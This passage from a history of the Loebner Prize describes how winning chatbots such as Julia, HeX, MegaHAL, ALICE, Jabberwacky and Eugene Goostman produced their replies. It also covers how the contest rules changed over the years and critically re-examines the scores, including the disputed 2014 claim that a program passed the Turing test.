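Entrants could not simply take these replies from a corpus. Wilks and Catizone wrote in *Human-Computer Conversation* in the late 1990s that the collections of English dialogue a program might learn from had "only very recently come into existence". Some entrants instead rewrote their scripts after reading what people had typed to earlier versions, and one trained a program on whatever text he could gather. Others wrote tens of thousands of replies by hand, or stored what users typed and used it to reply to other users. The table shows the winners who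 used these methods.

| Years won | Program | Author | Main source of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | TIPS | Thomas Whalen | Written answers about one subject |
| 1996 | HeX | Jason Hutchens | Stored replies, planned from old contest transcripts |
| 1997 | CONVERSE | David Levy's team | Scripts on 80 topics |
| 1998, 1999 | Albert One | Robby Garner | Written replies matched to stored phrases |
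| 2000, 2001, 2004 | ALICE | Richard Wallace | About 40,000 hand-written patterns |
| 2005, 2006 | Jabberwacky | Rollo Carpenter | Lines typed by earlier users |
| 2010, 2011 | Suzette, Rosette | Bruce Wilcox | Hand-written rules grouped by topic |
| 2013, 2016 to 2019 | Mitsuku | Steve Worswick | ALICE's patterns, much extended |
| 2014, 2015 | Rose | Bruce Wilcox | Hand-written rules grouped by topic |

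The dates mostly follow the list of winners on the Loebner Prize website, which stops at 2017 and names Worswick as the 2015 winner, though other records name Rose. Sources also disagree about 1996 to 1998. Wilks and Catizone, who worked on CONVERSE with Levy, write that CONVERSE narrowly beat "the 1998 winner", describing it as an Australian entry whose character was a 14-year-old girl stranded on an island. But Garner won in 1998. In *FYI:BOT* (1998), an email thread from that January, he threatens revenge if the organisers fail to send him his prize. The Australian winner was Hutchens, in 1996. *Introducing MegaHAL* (Hutchens and Alder, 1998) reports that his next program, SEPO, came second in 1997. Wilks and Catizone probably meant SEPO and got the year of Hutchens's win wrong.

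### Scripts rewritten from logs

Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University got his conversation by sending a program, Julia, into TinyMUDs, text-only online worlds where players moved from room to room and typed to whoever was there. From January 1990, Julia logged in as if it were another player. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) describes how it gave directions, carried messages and repeated gossip. Mauldin still wrote the replies himself, but the players showed him which ones he needed. *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994) describes four years of development that depended on constant contact with the players.

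Julia matched input against patterns with gaps, much as ELIZA did, and Mauldin had grouped the patterns by what the speaker wanted. Code that Julia shared with a simpler sister program has 24 patterns for questions about whether it is a machine, such as "are you" followed by "robot" and "you be" followed by "simulati". They all lead to the same few evasive answers. Foner thought that listing the most common remarks this way was enough for almost all cases.

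Mauldin also found his mistakes in the logs. Julia was the small-talk entry in 1991, and none of the ten judges took it for a person. When one of them asked its age, it gave the time since its launch: "I am 1 year and 10 months old, Judge." Mauldin then added a contest mode, in which Julia claimed to be 19 years older.

The weakness of this method is that contest judges don't say the same things as the players in the logs. Julia had a female name in a world full of young men, so much of its code dealt with turning down advances. When a player called Space-Ace asked for a kiss, it replied that it was "not into geeks", and when he denied being one, it told him to lose the pocket protector. Judges were unlikely to trigger much of this code. When nothing matched, Julia often fell back on ice hockey. Foner asked what it was carrying, and it replied that it followed the Pittsburgh Penguins. When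 he offered it "some cake with glass shards", it said that it adored cake, because its pattern matched "cake" and ignored the rest. ELIZA's pattern similarly ignored the "not" in "I am not sad".

Outside a contest, these faults did not always give Julia away. One player, whom Foner calls Barry, spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to seduce it. When he asked how it could answer so fast, it told him it had PMS, and he promised not to bother it while it had "this chemical imbalance". On 21 July he told it that he gave up and that it was a fake, but the next day he was still asking other players whether Julia was real. Foner could not decide whether Julia had passed a Turing test or Barry had failed one. But contest judges always knew they might be talking to a program, and nobody had told Barry that.

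Garner also learned from logs. His early program FRED compared each remark with phrases it had already seen and gave the reply attached to the closest one. It saved unfamiliar phrases so that he could write replies to them later. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reprints part of a 1995 conversation in which a judge asked FRED whether it liked the band Nine Inch Nails. FRED said that it didn't want to discuss religion, and later said that *Star Trek* had "most everything". The judge asked whether that included Nine Inch Nails, and FRED said yes. When the judge asked which series the episode came from, FRED replied, "No, he was a pirate." Each reply is attached to a stored phrase, but together the replies don't form a coherent conversation.

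Garner won twice with a later program, Albert One. His programs still seem to have had trouble with follow-up questions. In a chat from Princeton University's *Sample Chatbot Transcripts*, a program names a *Star Trek* film as its favourite. Asked why, it replies, "The Real Robby Garner programmed me for it". When the user asks whether the film is Robby's favourite too, the program replies that *Eraserhead* is a strange film.

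### Programs that chose the subject

Whalen and Levy tried to reduce the number of replies their programs needed by choosing the topic of conversation. Whalen had won the 1994 contest, which still had set topics, with a system for answering typed questions about a particular subject. For the open contest of 1995, he invented a university cleaner who could barely read, so he knew nothing from books or newspapers, and who worked nights, so he missed prime-time television. He also gave the cleaner a story to tell, in which his boss was about to fire him over a stolen radio.

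The program did well when judges asked about the story. When asked why the boss was angry, it explained about the radio. But one judge asked "where do you do your cleaning?" and got "What do you mean?", then asked whose office the cleaner cleaned and got "What?" Only the plainer question "where do you work?" matched a stored answer. Whalen came second to Weintraub. According to Hutchens, Whalen concluded that judges did not want to discuss subjects the program had raised. He also found that they tolerated a non sequitur more readily than "I don't know".

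Levy's team did better with much the same idea two years later. Wilks and Catizone say they took it from PARRY, which always seemed to have something to say. If a program is interesting or demanding enough to keep control of the conversation, the judge has fewer chances to ask the questions that would expose it. CONVERSE played Catherine, a 26-year-old British magazine editor living in New York, and a database held her birthday, tastes and relatives. Writers prepared scripts on 80 topics, including crime, abortion and *The Simpsons*, and most lines ended with a question. A second part of the program tried to answer whatever the judge asked. Numerical weights determined which part spoke next.

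In the 1997 transcript that Wilks and Catizone print, the program introduces itself as Catherine and asks about a news story from the night before, in which a lesbian couple had kissed in front of Bill Clinton at the White House. The judge calls it a publicity stunt. Over the next ten minutes he gives his views on the gay vote, Whitewater and Hillary Clinton. When he says the country needs a more honest leader, the program replies, "I guess that means you really think there's serious", breaks off, and goes on to Whitewater, and he doesn't seem to mind.

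The judge asks no questions in that transcript, so most of CONVERSE's coverage went untested. The script lines fit because they would fit almost any opinion about Clinton. The conversation would have gone differently if the judge had wanted to talk about something else, and Wilks and Catizone admit that a program that can't be diverted from its script is soon exposed. Topical scripts also go out of date. Somebody had to write the White House lines within a day or so of the event, and they would have sounded odd a month later.

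CONVERSE was also the first of these entries to draw on large collections of language data, and its makers' slogan was "big data, small program". They used a thesaurus, a dictionary of proper names and patterns of dialogue from a British corpus that had just become available. Their parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence, came from a company that had trained it on prose, so they had to correct much of its output on conversation. All this data helped the program interpret what the judge typed, but script writers still wrote most of what Catherine said.

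### HeX and the judges' own questions

Hutchens, then at the University of Western Australia, entered the 1996 contest partly to discredit it. He gave himself the month of February to write a program, and it won. He had announced beforehand that if it beat rivals with years of work behind them, "there is something wrong with the way the contest is structured".

Hutchens began by reading the transcripts of every previous contest. Judges nearly always ended a question with a question mark, and most of their questions began with a word like "what" or "where" or one of about twenty verbs. Judges also tried to trip programs up with arithmetic and nonsense words. The biggest giveaway was that programs repeated themselves word for word. The organisers also wrote on the Loebner Prize (1996) page that even the best programs gave themselves away almost at once, by bad grammar or by repetition. Hutchens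 thought long replies seemed more human than short ones.

HeX tried a series of methods on each sentence and stopped at the first that worked. It first looked for a stored reply it had not yet used, then checked for known tricks, which it answered with prepared jokes. Next it tried to generate a sentence, which it kept only if it met conditions such as containing at least two of the judge's keywords. Failing that, it inserted the judge's words into one of several hundred templates. As a last resort, it replied that the judge's grammar was bad.

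The character was Hutchens himself, which kept the biographical answers consistent without much planning. In his sample conversation, HeX says that it is called Jason and comes from Perth, and complains about the cold. The templates are harder to notice. When the user types that he is feeling great, HeX replies, "If you are feeling great, it's your business, mate!" When the user objects that this isn't very nice, HeX agrees that it isn't very nice and asks who cares.

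Hutchens had little dialogue data for HeX, only a few years of contest transcripts, but they contained exactly the kind of conversation the program would face. Mauldin had years of conversations with online players, which prepared Julia to talk to players rather than contest judges. HeX still worked only because Hutchens read the transcripts and wrote the replies himself, and he would have had to do this again for any other audience.

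### MegaHAL and learned word sequences

Hutchens's other program, MegaHAL, made up its own sentences. He entered an early version in 1996 alongside HeX, expecting it to come last, and a fuller one in 1998. MegaHAL used Markov models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the few items before it. Its models were fourth-order, meaning they looked back four items, but the spaces and punctuation between words counted as items too, so four items amounted to two words.

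According to Hutchens and Alder, MegaHAL first removed common words such as "the" and "what" from the user's sentence and changed some of the others, for example "my" to "your" and "why" to "because". It treated the remaining words as keywords and built each reply around one of them. One model extended the reply forwards from the keyword, choosing each new item according to how often it had followed the previous four. A second model, trained in the other direction, extended the reply backwards to its beginning. The program generated hundreds of candidate replies a second, each containing at least one of the user's keywords.

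To choose among them, MegaHAL calculated how surprising the keywords were in each candidate. For a keyword *w* that follows the sequence *s*, the measure is

I(w|s) = −log₂ P(w|s)

where P(w|s) is the probability that the model gave to that word in that place. A word with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. The program printed the candidate whose keywords had the highest score. Hutchens and Alder wanted this to make the replies original, and it did. But it also favoured sentences that put a keyword in an unlikely place, and an unlikely place for a word is often the wrong one.

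MegaHAL started with no language, so Hutchens had to find text to train it on. He used encyclopaedia entries, lists of quotations, lines from film and television scripts, sentences from old Loebner transcripts, some text in foreign languages, and sentences he wrote himself to give it a name, age and job. Very little of this was ordinary conversation. The program then kept learning from its users on the web. One of them typed that Roentgen discovered X-rays, asked who discovered them, and got the right answer. The user could have taught it a falsehood just as easily, because MegaHAL had learned only a sentence containing the words in the question.

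Most of its output was what Hutchens and Alder call gibberish. One reply to a user included "When we begin to resolve some of my thumbs" and then finished with the witches' line from *Macbeth* about something wicked. In the play, the passage begins "By the pricking of my thumbs", so the join is probably at "of my". Each half is normal English, and a model that looks at only two words at a time cannot detect that the halves come from different sentences.

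Hutchens did not have enough data to remedy this by making the program look further back. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000², or 10⁸, different two-word contexts. A corpus of 10 million words contains at most one new context per word, or 10⁷ in all, so it can cover at most a tenth of them. There are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible four-word contexts, and the same corpus can cover at most one in a billion.

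This exaggerates the problem, because most of those 10¹⁶ combinations are strings like "of the the of" that nobody will ever type. A fairer measure is how often a new sentence contains a context that is missing from the corpus. Hutchens and Alder do not report that rate for MegaHAL, but even a low rate can affect many sentences. If each word independently has a one-in-ten chance of following a missing context, a ten-word sentence has about a 65% chance of containing at least one. When a context is missing, the model has to predict from a shorter one or make no prediction.

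Contexts that appear only once cause the opposite trouble. The model has only one possible next word, then only one after that, so it repeats its training text. This may be why MegaHAL angered a user named Forrest by quoting the screenplay of *Forrest Gump* to him, since his name would have appeared in few other places. Unless the corpus is enormous, the program produces nonsense with short contexts and copies with long ones, so the complaint about too little data was correct for programs of this kind. Neural networks, which can treat similar contexts alike, later eased the problem, but they too needed far more text than Hutchens had.

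### ALICE and the commonest remarks

Wallace, who began ALICE in 1995, thought people's conversation was much less varied than such calculations suggest. In a 2002 Slashdot interview, he said that almost everything people typed to his program fell into about 45,000 categories. He concluded that a group of volunteers could write replies to nearly all of it.

Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* describes a program made up of categories, each of which pairs a pattern with a reply. A pattern may contain a wildcard that matches any words. Some patterns only rewrite the input. "Do you know who Socrates is" becomes "Who is Socrates", and the program starts again with the shorter question, so one written answer can serve dozens of wordings. The program also stores its own last sentence, so if it has asked whether the user likes movies, it can treat "yes" as the answer. Volunteers developed the file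 format, AIML, between 1995 and 2000, according to AbuShawar and Atwell (2015).

ALICE's patterns came from logs, as Mauldin's had, but its logs were much larger because it was on the web. Wallace called the process targeting. Whenever an input matched only a pattern with a wildcard, the software saved it and proposed a pattern one word longer. If many people typed something beginning "I like cheese" and the program had only "I like" plus a wildcard, it would suggest "I like cheese" plus a wildcard, and a person would write the reply. Wallace thought that people were very bad at guessing what others would type, so the advantage came from knowing the 10,000 most likely inputs before writing answers. Stern (2005), in *CAN YOU SPEAK ABOUT*, reports that Wallace's group was selling a list of the 10,000 most common inputs from ten years of conversations, with patterns based on them, for $999.

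The argument for this approach rests on Zipf's law. In many collections of language, an item's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second most common item appears about half as often as the first and the third about a third as often. Wallace found that what people typed to ALICE roughly followed this pattern. A programmer should therefore write replies to the most common inputs first, since each of them covers a great deal of conversation.

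The law also shows where this stops working. If people can make *N* different remarks, the share of conversation covered by replies to the *k* commonest is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

If *N* is a billion, replies to the 100 most common remarks would cover about 24% of what people say and take a few days to write. But 10,000 replies would cover only about 46%, and ALICE's 41,000 about 53%. After that, each tenfold increase adds around 11 percentage points. Reaching 90% would take some 120 million replies, and a person writing one every minute around the clock would need more than 200 years.

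The billion is an assumption, and ALICE's real coverage was probably better than estimated because wildcards let one pattern cover many remarks. The shape of the curve matters more than the exact figures. A judge also needs only one bad reply to identify the program. If ALICE covered 53% of remarks and each remark were independent, it would have about one chance in 600 of giving fitting replies to all ten remarks a judge typed.

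Wallace had two answers to this. One was evidence that conversation is narrow. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words people typed to ALICE, and on average only about two different words followed each first word, with fewer choices at every later step. The 95% figure is persuasive. The low number of following words may largely reflect the limited size of the logs, because a first word that appears only once can have only one successor, even if many words can follow it in English. Any finite sample will seem to run out of choices as sentences get longer, for the same reason that MegaHAL's longer contexts would have been rare.

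Wallace's other answer was the default reply, which he considered the real art of writing for ALICE. If a user typed "I need help" followed by anything else, the program asked them to put it in the form of a question, a reply that fits any problem. If nothing else matched, a bare wildcard caught the input, and the program picked a line like "What's your sign?" at random. Wallace tested about 40 such lines. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations, and a question about what caused the First World War to the shortest. He admitted that a significant share of inputs usually ended up at the bare wildcard. This weakens his claim that almost everything fell into 45,000 categories, because one of those categories accepts any sentence, whether or not the reply fits.

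ALICE also assumed that each casual remark can be answered without reference to what came before. Wallace thought this was true of most small talk between people, and it may be. But Turing's examiner asked about a spring day and then a winter's day, and the second question made sense only in light of the first. Many contest judges also asked questions that depended on earlier ones. ALICE's logs were also a poor sample of judges, since about half of its users were under 18 by Wallace's own count.

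Later winners extended the method without changing its basis. Worswick started Mitsuku from ALICE's files, spent years adding to them from users' conversations, and gave the program a store of facts about objects. When a user asked whether it could eat a house, Mitsuku could look up what a house is made of, find brick, and answer no. Worswick still had to enter the facts, but he did not have to write a separate answer for every object a user might suggest eating.

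Wilcox, who wrote Rose, disliked the number of patterns that ALICE needed. His own language, ChatScript, lets a rule refer to a whole set of related words, so a single rule about meat can match "beef", "bacon" and dozens of others. It also groups rules by topic and gives each topic lines that the program can volunteer, much as CONVERSE's scripts did. These features let a small team cover more for the same effort. Rose and Mitsuku also each kept to one character, because their authors had written its biography. But the features didn't supply replies to rare remarks, and both programs still needed evasions for those.

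### Replies from thousands of strangers

Carpenter, a British programmer, used his users' own words as replies instead of writing them himself. His program Jabberwacky, and its successor Cleverbot, stored what people typed and reused it. If the program types "Do you have any pets?" and a user answers "Two cats and a snake", it can give that answer when somebody else asks about pets. According to a report reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, the program analyses every utterance it receives, in any language, and searches its database for the statistically best response.

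This method came closer than any other in the contests to learning from recorded conversation. Every line had come from a person, so single replies could sound more natural than ones built from a template. Its coverage grew with each visitor, without Carpenter having to write new lines. He still told the reporter, "I need more data." He thought his programs would need a vast number of conversations, and the computing power to match, for serious commercial use or to pass the Turing test.

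More data would have given the program better answers to each question, but it would not have made the answers agree with one another. The cats and the snake belong to one user, and the reply to "Where do you live?" may come from another in Toronto. Suppose half the stored lines came from men and half from women, and a judge asks five questions whose answers reveal the speaker's sex. If each answer comes from a different user at random, all five will agree in only one conversation out of sixteen, whether the program draws on a thousand users or a million.

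Carpenter's program took account of the preceding conversation when it searched, which helps with follow-up questions. But to keep a whole life story consistent, it would need a stored conversation that had followed the same lines from the start. Such matches become rarer with every remark, as word sequences do in MegaHAL. Carpenter entered his winning programs under the names George and Joan, but naming a program George does not identify which of its stored answers belong to that character.

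Reusing what users typed caused another fault. Jabberwacky's users knew they were typing to a machine and often told it so, and the program stored these accusations with everything else. Cleverbot became known for insisting that the user was the robot. In 2011, researchers at Cornell University had two copies of it talk to each other. The copies soon began to argue, and one said it was a unicorn, not a robot.

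Worswick wrote Mitsuku by hand and gave it one steady character. Cleverbot reused millions of borrowed lines and had no consistent character, yet Google researchers gave the two the same score in a 2020 comparison of chatbots. Neural networks trained on other people's dialogue in the 2010s were inconsistent in the same way, and could name two different home towns within a few lines.

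## Later Loebner rules and disputed passes, 1992 to 2020

A list of winners shows which program the judges preferred each year, but not whether the programs of 2015 seemed more human than those of 1995. That comparison would have required the same test each time, and the organisers kept changing how long the conversations lasted, how the text reached the screen, who the judges were and what they had to decide. The table gives the rules for seven of the contests.

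| Year | Format | Best result for a program |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One partner at a time, about 13 minutes, set topics | 5 of 10 judges called it human |
| 2003 | One partner at a time, 5 minutes, marks from 0 to 5 | Average mark of 1.9 (best human 3.9) |
| 2006 | Program paired with a human, about 25 minutes, 100 points to divide | 28 points from one judge |
| 2008 | Program paired with a human, 5 minutes | 3 of 12 judges preferred it to the human |
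| 2009 | Program paired with a human, 5 minutes each | No judge preferred it |
| 2011 | Program paired with a human, 25 minutes | No judge preferred it |
| 2019 | Public exhibition, no hidden humans | Most votes for "most humanlike" |

### From set topics to paired comparisons

Judges in the first four contests had to keep to set topics. Education Week (1993) lists abortion, custom cars, cooking and martial arts among the topics at one of them, where referees walked around the room to monitor the discussions. The organisers dropped this restriction in 1995, but in 2003 judges still talked to one hidden partner at a time. From 2004 they compared a program directly with a person, as in Turing's game. Loebner held the 2004 and 2005 contests in his New York apartment. Announcing the 2005 contest in *It's That Time of Year Again*, Stern (2005) asked whether the address was somebody's home.

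The Loebner Prize (2005) rules for the 2006 contest are the most carefully designed of the series. They called for four programs, four confederates and four judges. Every judge met all the programs and confederates in pairs, one of each, and the pairs changed between judges so that no program faced the same confederate twice. Each program and confederate had to open by claiming to be either John, a man, or Joan, a woman, which is probably how Carpenter's winning program came to be called Joan. The judge had 27 minutes with each pair and divided 100 points between the two according to how human they seemed. Ties were forbidden, so a program that got 51 points or more was judged more human than the confederate.

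The same rules offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that beat a person in the eyes of two of the four judges, but no program ever won them. The bar was fairly low, since a program that beat the person in only a quarter of its comparisons would have had about a 26% chance of winning in any one year. Even if all four finalists beat the person in only 10% of their comparisons, one of them would have won the prize in about one contest out of five.

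Nobody won the $100,000 prize either, and its conditions changed. In 1991 it was offered to the first program to pass an unrestricted test by text. By 2001, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program also had to sound and look like a person. The BBC's live report from the contest (2015) mentioned only that a program had to fool half the judges, after which the competition would end.

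Loebner used that last rule to answer Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. Minsky called the contest a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field, and in 1995 he offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that the contest would stop when a program won the grand prize, and that Minsky was a co-sponsor because the winner would also collect Minsky's prize.

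The joke doesn't answer the charge. The contest did attract far more publicity than its programs deserved, and Shieber had already complained that it rewarded tricks. Its most useful product was probably the transcripts, which Loebner allowed anyone to study. Hutchens built a winning program from them, and later researchers used them to learn how judges decided.

### Why the scores don't form a series

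Shah (2009), who helped to organise the 2006 and 2008 contests, writes that the highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. She attributes the fall to the contest's move away from the five-minute, one-to-one conversations of 2003, when one judge had rated a program "probably a human", but that change was made by 2004 and so cannot explain a later fall. Part of the fall may be chance, since one generous judge is enough to set a year's highest score. Another likely cause is that in 2006 Loebner had the text sent one character at a time, so that each side watched the other type.

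Live typing stopped programs from using up time by reciting long jokes, because the judge could now interrupt. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) describes a 1996 conversation in which a program asked the judge for a joke, was refused, and told a long one of its own about a dog in a bar. The judge complained that it was not funny, and the program started another. By then three minutes had passed, and a program cannot make many mistakes while it is reciting a joke.

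The length of the conversation also mattered. Christian thinks that programs would easily win a five-second test, because the judge would barely have time to say hello, and that people would easily win a five-hour one. Conversations in Loebner's contests lasted five minutes in 2003, more than 20 in the next four years, five in 2008 and 2009, and 25 from 2010. The same program would have had different pass rates in different periods.

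The way organisers chose finalists also determined which kinds of program the judges met. For the 2011 Loebner Prize, organisers at the University of Exeter put the same 20 questions to each of 13 entries. They asked, for example, which is larger, an ant or an anteater, and how many letters are in "banana". They also mentioned a friend called Chris who liked football and later asked for his name. Twelve staff and students then voted for the most humanlike answers.

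Cleverbot came sixth and missed the final. It reused lines from past conversations, which suited small talk, but probably few users had ever told it how many letters are in "banana". One former entrant later wrote that he had stopped competing because his kind of program was bad at these questions, while "taught" programs with accurate answers did better. The screening therefore favoured programs with hand-written rules over those that learned from conversation.

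The ranking depended on the judges, even with the same programs on the same day. After the main contest, the Exeter organisers held a junior one, in which four schoolboys judged, with ten minutes per conversation. Like the adults, the boys picked out the machine every time, but they ranked Rosette, the adults' clear winner, last.

John Barnden, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, was a judge in 2006. In MIT Technology Review's *How to be human* (2006), he suggests that a program trained on call-centre conversations could probably handle customers' calls, but that passing Loebner's test would take broader knowledge and data.

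### People who seemed like machines

The contests also had no agreed baseline for humans. In 1991, judges mistook the Shakespeare enthusiast Cynthia Clay for a computer. Shah and Henry call this mistake the confederate effect in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* (2005). They studied it in the 2003 contest at the University of Surrey, where nine judges each had five-minute conversations with two hidden humans, called confederates, and eight programs. Judges gave a 5 for "definitely a human", 4 for "probably a human", 2 for "probably a machine" and 1 for "definitely a machine".

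The winning program, Jabberwock, averaged 1.928. The two confederates averaged 3.867 and 3.667, so neither reached "probably a human". Judge 4 gave the male confederate 1 and Judge 2 gave him 2, so the other seven must have given him about 4.3 on average. These scores suggest that most judges recognised him as human and a couple were confident that he wasn't. ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* instead took the confederates' averages to mean that judges were undecided about the people.

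Judge 4 was also the one who rated Jabberwock "probably a human". He told the male confederate that he had come by car, and the confederate called him an "ideologically unsound person" and asked what was wrong with the train. They then argued about buses. When the judge asked which bus went from Heatherside to the university, the confederate replied, "Any old bus." The confederate had lived there for 17 years, but he dodged the question much as a program would.

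Shah and Henry then gave four of the transcripts to 99 readers, 46 of them children aged 8 to 12, with one transcript each. Of the 25 who read the argument about buses, only four agreed that the confederate was a machine, and 19 thought that the judge was. One boy chose the confederate "because he knows a lot", the same mistake that was made about Clay. Readers were more divided over the other two conversations with people. The confederate was called a machine by 19 of 31 readers in one and 10 of 19 in the other, and neither result is clearly different from guessing. Of the 24 who read the Jabberwock transcript, 21 recognised it as a machine.

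These results suggest that Judge 4 was a poor judge, but they don't show that poor judging explains the whole effect. Some five-minute conversations with a real person contain too little for a reader to tell that the person is human. Shah and Henry suggest that the artificial setting, boredom and tiredness made people write stiffly.

### How confederates tried to seem human

The organisers usually let the confederates decide how to behave. A woman who was a confederate in 1996 recalls in Salon (1997) that the men assured her afterwards, with knowing smiles, that she had been "very convincing". She wondered whether the contest was an elaborate joke on the humans. The journalist Charles Platt, whom the 1994 judges found the most human, attributed his success to "being moody, irritable, and obnoxious".

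Brian Christian, an American writer, volunteered as a confederate for the 2009 contest in Brighton after reading that the best program of 2008 had come within one vote of fooling 30% of the judges. The organisers told him to be himself. He thought this was naive, because the programmers had been studying old conversations for years, and he spent months preparing.

The 2008 transcripts convinced him that the humans had been dull. One judge asked a confederate about her drive to the contest, and she answered "fairly long". When he asked about public transport, she answered "i could have", and then "i chose not to". The program paired with her had answered the judge's "HI" with "Amen to that". When he called it an evangelist, it replied with a version of the Lord's Prayer about bandwidth. The judge relaxed and started chatting with the program, but the confederate's terse answers made him ask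 stiffer questions, which drew more terse answers.

Christian therefore typed as much as he could and treated the live typing as speech. He interrupted, finished the judge's thoughts and filled every silence. In five minutes with the linguist Shalom Lappin he made 1,089 keystrokes, against 356 by Cleverbot in its conversation with the same judge. By his count, the typing passed from one side to the other 492 times in his conversation and 33 times in Cleverbot's. A program that waited for the judge to finish before answering could not have imitated this back-and-forth, however good its stored replies were.

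In Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?*, Christian adds that he gave many personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. Programs tended to make mistakes about such details, and one had told him both that it was happily married and that it was still looking for love.

No judge mistook a program for a person in 2009, and Christian won the award for the "Most Human Human". He credits himself and his fellow confederates with avenging 2008, when judges preferred a program to a person five times. The change in confederates probably helped, but the numbers are too small to prove it. In 2008, twelve judges each met five programs, so the five mistakes came from 60 verdicts, a pass rate of about 8%. In 2009, four judges each met three programs, giving 12 verdicts. At the same pass rate, 12 verdicts would include no mistakes about a third of the time. The 2008 winner, Elbot, also did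 not compete in 2009.

Christian's larger point still holds. A three-party test compares a program with particular people, who can try harder the next year, so the pass rate may fall even as the programs improve.

### Eugene Goostman and the 30% mark

Elbot's near miss in 2008 had already made 30% a target. Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, organised the contest that year and wanted it to follow Turing's test more closely. Their *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* (2010) describes how they chose the finalists through one-to-one conversations and used five-minute paired ones in the final. Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges, and one more would have brought it to 33%. Its author, Fred Roberts, was unimpressed, and Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* quotes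 him comparing it to a magic trick, which isn't magic once you know how it works.

Warwick and Shah later ran larger tests outside the Loebner Prize. The best program in these tests was Eugene Goostman, which Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, with Sergey Ulasen, had been developing since 2001. It plays a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who keeps a guinea pig. It came second in the 2005 and 2008 Loebner contests, but in 2011 it failed the Exeter screening, finishing eighth of the nine programs in the vote.

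In 2012, Eugene fooled 29% of the judges at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker. Dan Falk, a New Scientist writer and one of the judges, concluded in Gizmodo's *What its like to judge the Turing test* that a program could fool some of the judges some of the time, but not much more. In June 2014, Eugene fooled 33% of the 30 judges at the Royal Society in London, and the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a computer had passed Turing's test for the first time.

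Warwick and Shah (2015) later printed the ten successful conversations and each judge's verdict in *Can machines think?*. Each judge had five minutes to talk to Eugene and a person side by side, knowing that one was a machine, and then marked each as human, machine or unsure. Six of the ten judges marked Eugene as human. The other four marked it as unsure, and Warwick and Shah counted these as successes because the judge had not identified the machine.

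So 20% of the judges took Eugene for a human, and the announcement was wrong on this point. Warwick and Shah's 33% is defensible as the share of judges who failed to identify the machine, since it includes unsure verdicts. Counting unsure verdicts may also explain why *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014), a post on the organisers' blog, credits the program with 25% in 2008. Judges that year preferred a program to a person only five times, and three of those verdicts were for Elbot.

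Judges in a strict three-party test must pick one partner as the human. Shah and Warwick's judges did not have to, but their verdicts allow a rough estimate of how Eugene would have done if they had. Three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person it was paired with, seven gave both partners the same verdict, and 20 rated the person as more human. If the seven had split evenly, Eugene would have won about 6.5 of the 30 comparisons, or 22%, compared with 50% by chance.

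The sample is too small to show whether Eugene's true rate was above 30%, even on the organisers' count. With 10 successes in 30, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 51%. With six, it runs from about 10% to 37%. A program with a true rate of 25% would fool ten or more judges out of 30 about one time in five. Eugene was also the best of five programs that weekend, and the others scored 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%. Having several entrants made it more likely that one would score above 30% by chance. With 30 judges, the rise from 29% to 33% is equivalent to little more than one judge's verdict.

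Warwick and Shah read the 30% in Turing's forecast for 2000 as a pass mark. They also quote his later remark that a machine must fool a "considerable portion" of a jury, which sounds more like a criterion, though Turing gave no figure for it. If 30% were enough, Weintraub's program would have passed in 1991, when it fooled half the judges. Warwick replies that the 1991 contest doesn't count because a true test has no set topics.

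Their other arguments are better. They kept the conversations to five minutes because Turing did. Barnden, who had judged in 2006, adjudicated independently. They also used the stricter of two ways to count. Three more judges identified Eugene correctly but were wrong or unsure about the person, and counting them would have raised the result to 43%.

They also argue that a program imitating a person needs some character, and that Eugene did not reveal his in most of the ten conversations. The transcripts support this for his age, which comes up in only two. But four of the six judges who called Eugene human also marked him as a non-native speaker of English, so they had noticed his odd English and found an innocent reason for it. Veselov openly used the boy's age in the same way, saying it made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". PARRY's persona, a paranoid patient,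 had excused its odd replies in a similar way.

Besides its persona, Eugene relied on questions that fit any conversation. It asked where the judge came from in all ten conversations, often claiming to have forgotten to ask earlier, and asked about the judge's job in seven. Each judge met Eugene only once, so none of them saw the repetition. The judges typed between four and nine messages to it, which left little room for follow-up questions. One judge, an actress and writer, asked what it had eaten for breakfast. It refused to answer such a "provocative question", asked about her work, and then told her that it would read her books if they weren't too tedious. She found this rude and decided that Eugene was human. She marked the real woman beside it, who had talked about her disappointing exam results, as a machine.

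Warwick and Shah think that Eugene did well because it had a character, kept asking questions and made spelling mistakes, while the human participants were often dull. One man was judged a machine after giving only two short replies in five minutes, and a woman who joked about how many left hands she had scored 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. As Warwick and Shah point out, politicians also answer questions with questions. Evasion can fool a judge who accepts it as human, but a judge who keeps asking can usually get past it. A few days after the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Eugene how many legs a camel has and how many an ant has, and it answered both questions with "Something between 2 and 4."

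Researchers were mostly unpersuaded. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, disputed the claim in several interviews, according to the college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. A writer in Communications of the ACM accepted that Eugene had met the 30% criterion but noted that nobody treated it like Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess. Robby Garner, whose own program scored 20% at the same event, defended the result. He thought the 2014 event had come closest to a fair Turing test because it used enough ordinary judges. He had a point about the judges, since the Loebner finals by then usually had four, often academics and journalists.

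### The end of the Loebner Prize

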